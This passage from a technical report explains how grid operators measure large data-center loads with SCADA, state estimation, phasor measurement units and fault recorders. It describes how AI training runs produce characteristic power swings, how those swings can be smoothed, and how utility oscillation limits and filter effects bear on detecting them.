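Control-room operators need to know within seconds how much power a large site draws and whether any line is near its limit. Billing data arrive too late for this, so operators use SCADA. SCADA readings are less accurate than the billing meter's, but they show ramps and sudden drops that don't appear in interval totals.

### From the substation to the control room

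A transducer converts the instrument transformers' output into a small signal proportional to a quantity such as active power. In many substations, a digital protective relay, which signals a circuit breaker to open during a fault, calculates the same quantities. A remote terminal unit (RTU), a small industrial computer in the substation, collects the readings and the breaker positions.

The utility's control center polls the RTU. The control-room software, called an energy management system, displays the readings, compares them with limits and raises alarms. The utility then forwards the data to the RTO. PJM's *Manual 01* (2025) describes a private, encrypted network for this purpose, with duplicate links to two control centers. ERCOT's *Nodal Operating Guides Section 7* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Texas.

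The scan rate is how often the system collects a new reading. Chatterjee and colleagues give one to five seconds as typical for SCADA, but the RTOs' rules allow slower scans. PJM uses a two-second cycle for the data it needs to balance generation and demand, and a ten-second cycle for security monitoring. It requires general telemetry at least every ten seconds. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2021), which recommended the Texas telemetry rules, has the same ten-second limit. A NERC standard, *Balancing Authority Control*, sets a six-second limit, but only for the data that go into a region's overall balance. A utility could therefore receive readings from a data center every two seconds while the RTO receives them every ten.

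Breakers seldom open or close, so an RTU can report them by exception, sending a message only when the position changes. PJM also requires a full check every 30 minutes in case a message went missing. Power and voltage change constantly, so reporting them by exception requires a deadband, the smallest change that triggers a new report. With a deadband of 1 MW, a load could vary between 99.1 and 100.9 MW for hours while the recorded value stayed at 100 MW. AEMO's *Power System Operation Procedure* (2019), written for Western Australia's grid, includes a table of deadbands for such readings.

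A reading's time stamp may show when it was measured or when it reached the control center. PJM prefers short delays but sets no limit on them. Two readings with the same time stamp may therefore have been taken several seconds apart, which makes it hard to tell which of two sites changed first.

Each reading also has a data-quality flag. PJM uses four: good, manually substituted, telemetry failure and suspect. ERCOT has six, including one for values the utility calculated. These flags matter to anyone looking for the long, steady load of a training run, because a flat line can also come from a broken link or a number an operator typed in. Gaps are common enough to plan for. The 2021 Texas rules require 92% of telemetry points to be available at least 80% of the time in each quarter, so a point could be missing for 18 days in a quarter and still meet that standard.

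### What the utility can read at the site

A data center with its own transmission connection usually has these points:

| Point | What it tells the operator |
|---|---|
| Breaker status | Whether the site is connected, and through which lines |
| Active power (MW) | The site's net demand from the grid |
| Reactive power (MVAr) | How the site's equipment is affecting the voltage |
| Voltage | Whether the supply was normal at the time of the reading |
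| Current | How close a line or transformer is to its limit |
| Transformer tap position | How far the transformer is adjusting the voltage |

For equipment on the main transmission system, generally 100 kV and above, PJM requires transmission owners to send all of these except current. The utility can still use current readings in its own control room.

SCADA points are useful only if they are connected and labeled correctly. NERC's May 2026 alert on computational loads, *Essential Action to Industry*, advises transmission owners to test them before a site is energized and then confirm that the utility and the customer have consistent data.

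Access can be a problem when the customer owns the substation. The 2021 Texas rules require utilities to make reasonable efforts to get data from new customer-owned substations, but not to provide readings from a location whose owner refuses access. ERCOT must report the refusal to the market's independent monitor. The utility can still measure the line at its own end.

Much less information is available about a site that takes power at distribution voltage, such as 13.8 or 34.5 kV. The utility may measure only the feeder, the line that serves the data center and its neighbors. If the feeder carries 18 MW, the reading does not show whether the data center is using 12 MW or 15 MW. The RTO may see only the total for a transformer that supplies several feeders. PJM acknowledges that it may have less telemetry and less detailed models near distribution voltage than the equipment's owner has.

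ERCOT can also waive its telemetry standards for points that do not matter to its grid model. Its examples include substations with a peak load below 10 MW and at most two transmission lines, and substations at the end of a single line. A large data center may well be at the end of one, but its size would make a waiver harder to justify.

### Checking the readings against each other

The readings from a grid never agree perfectly. State estimation is a calculation that fits all of them to a model of the grid and finds the set of voltages and power flows that best explains them. It usually minimizes

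$$J(x) = \sum_i \left(\frac{z_i - h_i(x)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

where $x$ is the state of the grid, $z_i$ is a reading, $h_i(x)$ is the value that the model predicts for it, and $\sigma_i$ is the reading's expected error. The difference $z_i - h_i(x)$ is the residual. If there are more readings than the calculation needs, a false one usually leaves a large residual.

A simple example grid has three buses, the points where lines, generators and loads meet. A power plant at bus A produces 140 MW, a town at bus B uses 40 MW, and a data center at bus C uses 100 MW. Three identical lines without losses connect the buses, so the flow from A to C must equal the flow from A to B plus the flow from B to C. The true flows are 60 MW from A to B, 80 MW from A to C and 20 MW from B to C.

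Now suppose the data center's telemetry falsely reads 70 MW and every other reading is correct. If the estimator gives all six readings equal weight, it produces this fit:

| Reading | Measured (MW) | Fitted (MW) | Residual (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant at A | 140 | 132.5 | +7.5 |
| Town at B | 40 | 47.5 | −7.5 |
| Data center at C | 70 | 85 | −15 |
| Line A to B | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Line A to C | 80 | 72.5 | +7.5 |
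| Line B to C | 20 | 12.5 | +7.5 |

The largest residual, at the data center, is only half of the 30 MW error because the fit spreads the rest across the other readings. If the estimator discards the data center's reading and repeats the calculation, the other five readings agree perfectly and give a load of 100 MW. They would give the same answer if the reading were missing.

This check depends on having more readings than the model needs. If the control room had only the two load readings, 40 and 70 MW, they would fit the model exactly, so the error would leave no residual. A real change in load does not leave a lasting residual either. If the data center cut its demand to 70 MW and the plant reduced its output to match, the line flows would change to 50, 60 and 10 MW and all six readings would agree.

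ERCOT also uses a simpler test, which adds up the readings at each bus and alerts operators if the imbalance exceeds the greater of 5 MW and 5% of the largest line's normal rating. The lines in the example are rated at 200 MW, so the limit is 10 MW. The two lines deliver 100 MW to bus C and the load reading is 70 MW, so the 30 MW gap would raise an alarm, but an under-reading of 9 MW would not. On the earlier GB200 assumptions, 9 MW could power almost $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations over 90 days, nearly three times the European threshold. The energy balance on a dedicated line, with billing-grade meters at both ends, could detect a much smaller discrepancy.

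When bad data disrupt ERCOT's grid calculations, the utility has ten minutes to correct the data or substitute another measurement. If it does neither in that time, the utility and ERCOT agree on a value by phone, and the utility enters it by hand. This keeps the calculations running, but the record for that period contains an estimate.

### What a computing load looks like

An operator can easily follow a data center's daily load shape and slower ramps. If a site adds 60 MW over ten minutes, a SCADA system that scans every four seconds collects 150 readings during the ramp. Chatterjee and colleagues describe conventional data centers as fairly smooth loads because many independent tasks average out, while AI training makes the power of many servers rise and fall together.

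A trip appears as a drop in load between two scans. The operator can time it to within about four seconds but cannot tell whether the load dropped in a tenth of a second or over three seconds. The voltage dip that caused the trip may not appear. If a dip lasts a tenth of a second and the system takes one instantaneous reading every four seconds, the chance of recording it is 2.5%.

Breaker status narrows the possible causes when a site's load drops. An open breaker means the line through it no longer supplies the site. If the breakers are closed and the voltage is normal but the load is near zero, the site may have moved to its own batteries and generators, or its computers may have stopped. The load's return is usually easier to follow than its loss, especially if the site reconnects in stages. NERC advises planners to collect each site's expected ramp rates and reconnection timing, which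 operators could compare with the readings.

Swings that last a few seconds are harder to interpret. If the load in the earlier example, which swings between 94 and 106 MW every 2.5 seconds, is scanned every four seconds, the readings are scattered. Suppose the operator has set an alarm at 105 MW. If the first scan falls on a peak, every fifth reading is 106 MW, so the alarm sounds every 20 seconds and clears four seconds later. If the scans start a quarter of a second later, the highest reading is 104.9 MW and the alarm never sounds, although the load is the same. Small irregularities in real scan times would make the alarm come and go unpredictably. Dominion Energy's operators have dealt with overload alarms from a training site in Virginia.

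The same swings can make the bus-balance test fail even though both instruments are working properly. If the line reading is taken when the load is at 106 MW and the load reading when it is at 94 MW, the 12 MW gap exceeds the 10 MW limit.

Scan rates also limit which rules a utility can enforce with SCADA. Chatterjee and colleagues report that ERCOT has proposed barring large loads from repeatedly changing by more than 10 MW within any five seconds. The 12 MW swing would break that rule, but the load would look constant in perfectly regular ten-second scans, as it does in five-second scans, so ERCOT would need a faster instrument to enforce the limit.

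### How telemetry compares with billing data

PJM requires general telemetry to be within 5% of the true value, and billing measurements to be within 1%. For a 100 MW load, those limits are 5 MW and 1 MW. Good telemetry can be much more accurate than the 5% limit requires. PJM's guideline for equipment on lines to neighboring regions gives full-scale errors of 0.3% for voltage transformers, 0.5% for current transformers, and 0.25% each for the transducer and the RTU. If those errors are independent, they combine to about 0.7% of full scale.

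Telemetry is better than billing data for determining when a load changed, but worse for determining how much energy the site used. An analyst can add up the power readings to estimate energy, but any steady error in the readings remains in the total. In ERCOT's lightning example, the SCADA total was 30 MWh when the billing meter recorded 26 MWh. However, PJM allows averaged telemetry as a backup for a billing meter if the parties agree it is accurate enough.

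The two records also have different legal roles. Billing data determine who owes money, so PJM requires owners to test billing meters every two years and adjusts accounts if a test finds an error above 1%. Telemetry supports operating decisions, and equipment owners set their own testing programs for it. PJM can ask them to investigate when a reading differs greatly from the state estimate. The billing record would give an inspector stronger evidence of how much energy a data center had used.

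### When load disappears without an explanation

Suppose a region's demand falls by 300 MW in a few seconds. Breaker records and relay alarms may show that a line had a fault at about the same time. Telemetry from three large substations accounts for 200 MW of the drop. The other 100 MW may be spread across feeders that the RTO does not monitor individually. A substation may also serve several data centers, and if the utility sends only the substation's total, the RTO cannot tell which data centers reduced their load.

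Even when the operator can identify the site, they may not be able to tell from the readings what happened there. The switches that move servers to batteries are on the customer's side of the point of interconnection, and SCADA does not usually include their positions. A protective transfer, a deliberate cut in demand, a software crash and the end of a training run can all appear as a sudden fall in active power with the utility's breakers still closed.

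Calling the site may be the quickest way for control-room operators to learn what is happening at a data center. In an alert, NERC advises grid operators to set up direct communication with computational loads for both normal and emergency conditions. An earlier NERC survey found that grid companies generally lacked adequate processes for managing the risks from these loads.

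## How a training run shows in electrical power

Control-room readings can show that a data center's load is swinging without showing why. AI training causes swings because developers divide the work among thousands of accelerators, which compute at the same time and then pause together to exchange results.

### One iteration

Training repeats a cycle, called an iteration, many thousands of times to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes the power use in each part of the cycle.

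Each accelerator starts with its own share of a batch of training data. In the forward pass, it runs the data through the model to get predictions. In the backward pass, it calculates gradients, which show how to change each weight to reduce the error. Both passes require heavy arithmetic, so the accelerator runs near its rated power.

The accelerators then combine their gradients over the network, so that every copy of the model gets the same update. No accelerator can start the next iteration until this exchange is finished. Their arithmetic units do little work meanwhile, and power can fall close to the idle level. Engineers overlap some of the communication with computation, which shortens the dip, but most large jobs still have a pause. Letting accelerators update at different times would avoid the pause, but would somewhat reduce accuracy or training speed.

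Synchronization makes swings in total power much larger. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a calculated swing of 66.7 MW at the grid connection for 100,000 H100 accelerators, assuming that 10% of the power is lost before it reaches them. That works out to a 600-watt swing at each accelerator. In a synchronized job that spends half its time at each level, the total is always about 33 MW above or below its average. If the same accelerators switched between the two levels independently, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically be about 0.1 MW from its average.

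Because the site's wiring does not smooth out a synchronized swing in power, the same step reaches the power distribution units, the substation and the point of interconnection, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026).

### Time scales of a run

Chatterjee and colleagues put the iteration cycle at about 0.1 to 1 Hz, or one iteration every one to ten seconds. Power also varies within the high-power phase as the accelerators move between calculations. Some of these faster fluctuations may fall between 5 and 59 Hz.

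Other events happen less often. A checkpoint saves the model's progress to storage, and power drops while the accelerators wait. Developers may also pause training to evaluate the model, which requires forward passes but no exchange of gradients. If a machine fails, the whole job may stop and restart from the last checkpoint.

| Event | Time scale | Likely effect on power |
|---|---|---|
| Changes within the high-power phase | 5 to 59 Hz for some | Fast ripple |
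| Iteration | 0.1 to 1 Hz | Regular swing |
| Checkpoint | Power can change in under a second; repeats after minutes or hours | Brief dip |
| Evaluation | Often minutes | Lower or less regular load |
| Failure and restart | Sudden drop; minutes or longer to recover | Gap at irregular times |
| Start and end of the run | Seconds to minutes; weeks apart for a long run | Large lasting step |

Checkpoints saved every 30 minutes recur at about 0.0006 Hz, far below the range that engineers usually examine for oscillations. They are easier to find by looking for regularly spaced dips in power.

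### Why one cycle produces several frequencies

Power does not rise and fall smoothly during an iteration. It jumps up, stays high, then drops, so the record looks more like a square wave. Mathematically, a square wave is a sum of smooth waves at its own frequency and at multiples of it, called harmonics. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, give the amplitude of each one:

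$$A_h = \frac{4P_f}{h\pi}\left|\sin(h\pi D)\right|$$

Here $h$ is the multiple, $P_f$ is half the full swing, and $D$ is the duty cycle, which is the fraction of each iteration spent at high power.

The load in the earlier example moves between 94 and 106 MW at 0.4 Hz. If it instead jumps between these two levels, $P_f$ is 6 MW. The table compares an iteration split equally between high and low power with one that spends 70% of its time at high power.

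| Frequency (Hz) | Amplitude at $D = 0.5$ (MW) | Amplitude at $D = 0.7$ (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A single training job can produce evenly spaced peaks in a frequency analysis. If a job runs 0.4 iterations per second, an analyst who noticed only the peak at 1.2 Hz would think the iterations were three times as fast as they are. Shortening the communication phase changes the relative heights of the peaks even if the iteration time stays the same.

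Real jumps are not instantaneous because power supplies spread a facility's ramps over roughly 50 milliseconds, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026). A steady ramp of that length would reduce the harmonics near 5 Hz by about 10% and remove any at 20 Hz.

### What recordings show

Choukse and colleagues recorded the power of a training job they call "at-scale" on racks of H100 accelerators. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz. The top of that band is above the range Chatterjee and colleagues give for iterations, and harmonics may account for part of the difference.

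NERC's white paper *Characteristics and Risks of Emerging Large Loads* (July 2025) includes a high-speed recording of a 50 MW block of a 200 MW training site as a run began. In the fastest ramp, demand changed at 1.9 per unit a second for about 250 milliseconds. If one unit is the block's 50 MW, that is a change of about 24 MW. Jagged spikes continued for about five minutes while training was active, and the load could move between training and saving a checkpoint in under a second. An engineer on the staff of Missouri's utility regulator attached the paper to her testimony in a case about large customers (Eubanks, *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks, P.E.*, 2025).

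The white paper reports power changes of 35 to 70 MW or more within a minute at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis as training starts and stops. It also describes a data center whose load fell from about 450 MW to 40 MW in 36 seconds, stayed near 7 MW for about four hours, then returned to 450 MW in a few minutes. The paper does not identify that site's workload, and the power record alone does not show the cause of this or other sudden drops.

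Few recordings of this kind are public. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, built their load profiles from research on computing hardware because measurements from the newest data centers were unavailable. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents in November 2026 and found that almost all the simulation studies of these swings used synthetic profiles or profiles derived from computing data. Dominion Energy's year of recordings from a site in Virginia is an exception.

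### How other workloads differ

Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, uses similar accelerators, but NERC's white paper reports that it does not produce the rapid ramps of training and checkpointing. Krajacic and colleagues expect smaller swings because fewer servers work together on each request. An inference site's load can still rise and fall over the day with user demand.

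Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a narrower task, can produce power cycles much like those of the original training. In Ko and Zhu's model, the frequency ranges overlap, at 0.3 to 0.7 Hz for fine-tuning and 0.5 to 1.5 Hz for training. Fine-tuning also has deeper drops in power, averaging 80% of the high-power level compared with 30% for training, and fluctuates little late in the job. These differences are modeling assumptions, not data-center measurements, so they are weak grounds for telling the two apart. Reinforcement learning is even harder to classify because it alternates between generating answers and updating the model, so its power may look like inference at some times and training at others.

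Ordinary cloud computing usually draws power much more smoothly because its processors change power at different moments, as Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* illustrates. Cryptocurrency mining is also fairly steady in normal operation, although miners often cut their load when electricity prices rise. At one mine in NERC's white paper, a telecommunications failure upset the controls and made the load oscillate by about 25 MW, so faulty controls can produce swings as large as those of a training job. The mine later dropped 298 MW in 25 seconds on an operator's instruction, almost the same rate as the unidentified data center's fall. *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads* (Yazdanpanah, 2025) reports oscillations of about 40 MW in the telemetry of a large load in Texas in July 2024, but doesn't identify its workload.

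### Smoothing the swings

Data-center operators have their own reasons to remove these swings. Repeated swings can strain equipment on the site and, at certain frequencies, generators far away. Sudden, lasting changes in load are also a problem because power plants can take one to 90 minutes to respond, according to Nvidia. Operators can smooth the load with software, controls built into the accelerators, or stored energy.

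To compare the methods, suppose a site's accelerators draw their full rated power of 100 MW for 1.75 seconds, then 50 MW for 0.75 seconds. The comparison assumes that each method works perfectly and ignores storage losses.

| Method | Remaining swing (MW) | Average power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 85 |
| Software fills every dip to full power | 0 | 100 |
| Accelerator power floor at 65% | 35 | 89.5 |
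| Accelerator power floor at 90% | 10 | 97 |
| Energy storage | 0 | 85 |

Software can fill dips in power by running extra calculations whenever the main job pauses. Firefly, a system built by Choukse and colleagues, does this with matrix multiplications whose results are not used, and it can raise an accelerator to its full rated power. Countering a 20 Hz swing means acting every 50 milliseconds, so Firefly reads accelerator activity every millisecond, which takes up a considerable share of the servers' CPU capacity. It slowed training by less than 5%, but a fault in the extra work can crash the training job. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* presents another software method that uses a millisecond activity signal.

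Nvidia's GB200 accelerators have hardware controls for the same purpose. Operators can limit how fast power rises and falls, set a minimum power level during a job, and choose how long to hold that level after work stops. Choukse and colleagues tested a floor at 65% of rated power on real accelerators. They also simulated a 90% floor, the highest the GB200 allows, on their recorded training job, and energy use rose by 10.5%. The added energy does no training, so estimates of computation from the billing meter would be too high unless corrected for smoothing.

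Even with the highest floor, accelerator power can still vary by at least 20% of the rating, because accelerators can exceed their rated power by about 10% for around 50 milliseconds. Choukse and colleagues conclude that the smoothing feature alone could not keep a 100 MW job within a 10 MW range. Power supplies in the racks usually absorb the brief overshoots, which would make the swing at the point of interconnection smaller. The smoothing hardware also has a limited life, and the GB200 tracks how much it has been used.

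Energy storage avoids most of the waste. Batteries or capacitors charge when the accelerators are communicating and discharge when the accelerators are computing. In the example, storage must supply only about 7.3 kilowatt-hours per cycle. Choukse and colleagues prefer to put the storage in the racks, so that the equipment between the racks and the grid also carries a steady load.

Smoothing the start or end of a job requires far more storage than smoothing an iteration. If the computing load suddenly falls by 60 MW and the operator wants grid demand to decline evenly over ten minutes, the storage must absorb 5 MWh, nearly 700 times as much as in one iteration. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend using storage for the iterations and accelerator or software controls for the ramps. The load at the point of interconnection would then rise gradually, stay nearly steady for a long period,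 and fall gradually. Billing and SCADA records would still show all three stages.

A battery cycling constantly at 0.4 Hz would go through 34,560 small cycles a day. Raggi (2026) warns in *Rethinking battery roles in AI data centres* that such cycling can age backup batteries and leave them with less charge for an outage. Raggi works for Vertiv, which sells power equipment, and proposes UPS controls as a remedy. Canary Media's *A new class of batteries helps data centers play nicely* reports that the startup ON.Energy sells a battery system that it says protects the grid from data centers' disturbances.

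These products show that smoothing is available, but not how well it works at the grid connection. Cheerla and Yogarathnam found that researchers had mostly tested proposed remedies on facility models not validated against measurements.

### Limits on swings

Utilities and grid operators have begun to set or propose limits. Chatterjee and colleagues summarize four of them, and Cheerla and Yogarathnam report Southern Company's. The last column shows how each limit applies to the smooth 12 MW swing at 0.4 Hz from the earlier example.

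| Utility or operator | Limit | Would the 12 MW swing comply? |
|---|---|---|
| American Transmission Company (ATC), upper Midwest | 25 MW for repeated changes within 5 seconds and for oscillations above 0.1 Hz | Yes |
| ERCOT, Texas | 10 MW for repeated changes within 5 seconds | No |
| Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO) | 16 kilowatts in any 100 milliseconds; ±160 kilowatts for sub-synchronous oscillations | No; it changes by up to 1.5 MW in 100 milliseconds |
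| PSEG Long Island, New York | From 1 to 5 Hz, 10 MW in two neighboring frequency bins and 20 MW overall; from 5 to 55 Hz, 3.5 MW in two neighboring bins | Yes; 0.4 Hz is below both bands |
| Southern Company | 10 MW from 0.1 to 5 Hz; 2.5 MW from 5 to 55 Hz, in bins 0.1 Hz wide | Yes if the limit applies to amplitude (6 MW), no if it applies to the full swing |

Alberta's figures may change after site-specific studies, and North America has no common limit. NERC's 2026 guideline on large loads is voluntary, as Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* explains.

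Most of these limits would weaken the signature of training without removing it. A site could meet ERCOT's limit by reducing the 12 MW swing to 9 MW, and the 2.5-second rhythm would remain. Because the limits are in megawatts rather than percentages, they require more smoothing from larger sites. A 10 MW swing is 10% of a 100 MW load but only 1% of a 1,000 MW load. Alberta's rule is much stricter, since at 0.4 Hz its 100-millisecond limit would allow a smooth swing of only about 130 kilowatts. Ordinary changes in a large site's cooling load could easily mask a swing that small.

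## Phasor measurement units and waveform recorders

SCADA is usually too slow to time the iterations of a training run. Phasor measurement units (PMUs) and waveform recorders sample the voltage and current waveforms directly, often thousands of times a second. A PMU reduces the samples to a few numbers for each report, while a waveform recorder stores the samples themselves.

### From samples to a phasor

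Grid voltage is normally close to a smooth 60 Hz wave, so two numbers, its size and its timing relative to a reference wave, describe it well. A phasor combines them as a magnitude and an angle. A synchrophasor is a phasor with a time stamp from a clock that distant sites share, usually through satellite signals.

To calculate a phasor, the PMU takes a short window of samples and compares them with a 60 Hz reference. The international standard for PMUs, IEC/IEEE 60255-118-1, gives this reference method:

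$$\tilde X = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{G}\sum_k W_k\,x_k\,e^{-j2\pi f_0 k/f_s}, \qquad G=\sum_k W_k$$

Here $x_k$ is a sample, $W_k$ is its weight, $f_0$ is 60 Hz and $f_s$ is the number of samples per second. The exponential represents a cosine and a sine wave at 60 Hz. The weights filter out signals that are not near 60 Hz.

Four equally weighted samples from one cycle of a 230 kV line's voltage to ground might be 185.0, 32.6, −185.0 and −32.6 kV. At those four moments the exponential equals 1, $-j$, −1 and $j$. The resulting phasor has a real part of 130.8 kV and an imaginary part of −23.1 kV, so its magnitude is 132.8 kV and its angle is −10°. The voltage therefore peaks 10°, or about 0.46 milliseconds, after the reference.

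If the site draws 100 MW at a power factor of 0.95, the current phasor is 264 amperes at −28.2°. The 18.2° difference between the voltage and current angles is $\varphi$ in the power formula, so the PMU's output also gives active and reactive power.

Comparing angles between sites requires accurate clocks, because an error of one microsecond shifts an angle by about 0.02°. *Applicability and Limitation Analysis of PMU Data and Phasor Concept* (Ou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the time stamp should mark the middle of the measurement window. If a PMU with a one-cycle window stamps the end instead, the phase of a 5 Hz oscillation appears shifted by 15°.

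### Filter classes and reporting rates

The standard defines two classes of PMU. P-class units, intended for protection, respond quickly, and their reference filter uses a window about two cycles long. M-class units, intended for measurement, reject unwanted frequencies more strongly and usually need longer windows. The M-class reference filter spans about 19 cycles at 30 reports a second, 10 at 60 and 4 at 120. Manufacturers may use other filters if their devices pass the standard's tests.

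Those tests measure total vector error, the distance between the reported phasor and the true one as a percentage of the true magnitude. The limit is 1% for a steady wave and 3% for an oscillating one, and the 3% limit applies to oscillations up to 2 Hz for P-class units and 5 Hz for M-class units. These limits are the same at 30, 60 and 120 reports a second. Going from 30 to 120 reports a second raises the half-rate limit from 15 to 60 Hz without extending the range in which the standard guarantees accuracy.

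### Why fast oscillations shrink

When a load's power oscillates, the size of its current wave rises and falls. If the oscillation has frequency $\Delta f$ and changes the wave's size by a fraction $m$ in each direction, then

$$[1+m\cos(2\pi\Delta f t)]\cos(2\pi f_0 t)=\cos(2\pi f_0 t)+\frac{m}{2}\cos[2\pi(f_0+\Delta f)t]+\frac{m}{2}\cos[2\pi(f_0-\Delta f)t]$$

The waveform therefore contains the original 60 Hz wave and two smaller waves, called sidebands, at frequencies above and below it. For a 100 MW load that swings smoothly between 94 and 106 MW at 0.4 Hz, $m$ is 0.06, and the current has sidebands of about 8 amperes each at 59.6 and 60.4 Hz. A 20 Hz oscillation produces sidebands at 40 and 80 Hz.

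A PMU's filter passes the 0.4 Hz oscillation's sidebands almost unchanged because they are close to 60 Hz. It weakens sidebands farther from 60 Hz, which shrinks the oscillation in the reported phasor by the same proportion. The formula for the P-class reference filter implies that the filter keeps about 98% of a 5 Hz oscillation, 81% at 15 Hz and 49% at 27 Hz. Chatterjee and colleagues calculate that the M-class reference filter keeps just over 60% of a 10 Hz oscillation at 30 reports a second, about 90% at 60 reports a second and almost all of it at 120.

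Some windows can hide an oscillation completely. A five-cycle window lasts a twelfth of a second, exactly one period of a 12 Hz oscillation. If the window weights all samples equally, the highs and lows cancel and the phasor looks steady. An oscillation just above 12 Hz appears inverted, so the record shows power falling when it is rising. Ou and colleagues call this inversion a phase flip.

They also argue that no phasor can accurately represent an oscillation with unequal sidebands. In their example, one sideband was half the size of the other, and the best phasor fit left an error of 2.5%. However, they let only the phasor's magnitude vary in the fit. A phasor whose angle also oscillates can represent unequal sidebands, so the example is weak evidence against phasors in general.

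### Tests on a commercial PMU

Chatterjee and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) tested these effects in simulations and on a real device. In one simulation, they passed a 20 Hz oscillation through the M-class reference filter at 60 reports a second. The output had the correct frequency, but its peak-to-peak amplitude fell by 80%, from 0.25 to 0.05 per unit.

For the hardware tests, a simulator generated waveforms with known oscillations, and an amplifier raised them to voltages suitable for a commercial PMU. The PMU sent its phasors back to the simulator for comparison. In M-class mode, the PMU used a six-cycle window.

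| Oscillation | At 30 reports a second | At 60 reports a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz | Correct size in both classes | Correct size in both classes |
| 8 Hz | Little loss in P-class; more in M-class | 9% loss in both classes |
| 15 Hz | Not visible | Noticeable loss, greater in M-class |
| 27 Hz | Not visible | 72% loss in P-class; nearly 100% in M-class |

At 15 and 27 Hz, the device lost more of the signal than the reference filters did. These results come from one PMU, and another manufacturer's could perform better or worse. Some manufacturers advertise accuracy over a wider range than the standard requires. The label "BW11.8", for example, means the error stays below 3% up to 11.8 Hz.

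These losses matter when a utility limits how much a load may oscillate. PSEG Long Island's limit above 5 Hz is 3.5 MW on either side of the average. Chatterjee and colleagues simulated a load that exceeded this limit with a 4.8 MW oscillation at 20 Hz. The waveform samples revealed the violation, but phasors calculated from the same samples did not, even with a P-class filter and 120 reports a second. By the filter's formula, about 68% of the oscillation would remain, or 3.3 MW, which is below the limit. At 1 Hz, both methods gave the same result. PSEG Long Island requires waveform data with at least 600 samples a second to check compliance with its limit.

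Sources disagree about where its limits for slower oscillations begin. Chatterjee and colleagues give the lower band as 1 to 5 Hz, while *Comparative Analysis of Large Load Interconnection Requirements Across U.S. Transmission Entities* (2026) gives 0.1 to 5 Hz. If the second figure is right, the limits apply to the 12 MW swing at 0.4 Hz. The swing would still comply, because its amplitude is 6 MW and the stricter of the two limits in that band is 10 MW.

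A utility that knows its PMU's filter can correct the result, in this case by dividing 3.3 MW by 0.68 to recover the true 4.8 MW. Manufacturers often keep their filter designs private, but a laboratory can measure the losses by feeding known oscillations into the device. The correction fails if the filter has removed the oscillation or if aliasing has changed its frequency.

ERCOT faces the same problem with its proposed power variation limit of 10 MW within five seconds. *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement* (Zhang and Rose, 2026) says that enforcement may need PMUs that report more than 30 times a second, and that fault recorders may need additional triggers.

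### The 23 Hz oscillation in Texas

A PMU in Texas gave the wrong frequency and size for an oscillation at a large cryptocurrency mine in 2024. ERCOT's agenda for its *LFLTF Meeting* (2025) lists the case as "Crypto Data Center Oscillation Event", so it is not an example of AI training.

In *Large Loads and Their Impact on the Grid*, an ERCOT presentation, Meier (2025) reports that ERCOT first noticed swings of about 40 MW when the site was drawing more than 300 MW. Meier dates those swings to September, but ERCOT (2026) says the whole event lasted from July to October. The 40 MW swings that Yazdanpanah reports in a large load's telemetry in July may therefore have come from the same mine. SCADA was too slow to show what was happening.

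In October, a PMU at the point of interconnection, reporting 30 times a second, showed an oscillation of about 7.5 Hz and 25 MW peak to peak. A digital fault recorder at the same place showed the same oscillation at about 23 Hz and 50 MW. PNNL's webinar slides give the PMU figure as 15 to 20 MW, which would mean the PMU missed even more of the amplitude.

The false frequency follows from the reporting rate. A 23 Hz oscillation completes about 77% of a cycle between reports. Those reports fit equally well on a slower wave that moves 23% of a cycle in the other direction. The apparent frequency is

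$$f_{\text{alias}}=|f_{\text{true}}-nF_s|=|23-30|=7\text{ Hz}$$

where $F_s$ is the reporting rate and $n$ is the whole number that puts the result below half that rate. A reading of 7.5 Hz would match a true frequency of 22.5 Hz, close to the recorder's approximate figure. Oscillations at 37.5 and 52.5 Hz would also appear at 7.5 Hz, so the PMU record alone could not identify the true frequency.

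The PMU's filter explains the smaller size. At 23 Hz, the P-class reference filter keeps about 60% of an oscillation, close to the half that appeared in Texas. The M-class filter for 30 reports a second would have removed nearly all of it. Stronger filtering would have prevented the false frequency, but it might also have kept the engineers from seeing the oscillation in the PMU data.

The fault recorder took 20 samples per 60 Hz cycle, which is 1,200 samples a second, not the roughly 120 that Chatterjee and colleagues calculate. The difference matters because a recorder taking 120 samples a second could not correctly represent the 83 Hz upper sideband of a 23 Hz oscillation, whereas one taking 1,200 could.

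ERCOT traced the oscillation to old firmware on some of the mine's equipment and limited the load until the firmware was updated. *Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads* (Fan, Yazdanpanah et al., 2026) reports that the oscillation began at about 320 MW and subsided as demand fell. The paper's detailed simulation closely matched the fault recorder's data. Yazdanpanah describes an earlier simulation that used typical values where information about the site was missing, which shows how hard it can be to model a private facility from measurements at its boundary.

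### Fault recorders and power-quality meters

A digital fault recorder samples continuously but usually saves data only when something triggers it, such as a sharp fall in voltage, a surge in current or the operation of a protective relay. It saves samples from shortly before the trigger as well as after it. Triggered recording works well for a short circuit, which can multiply the current within a cycle.

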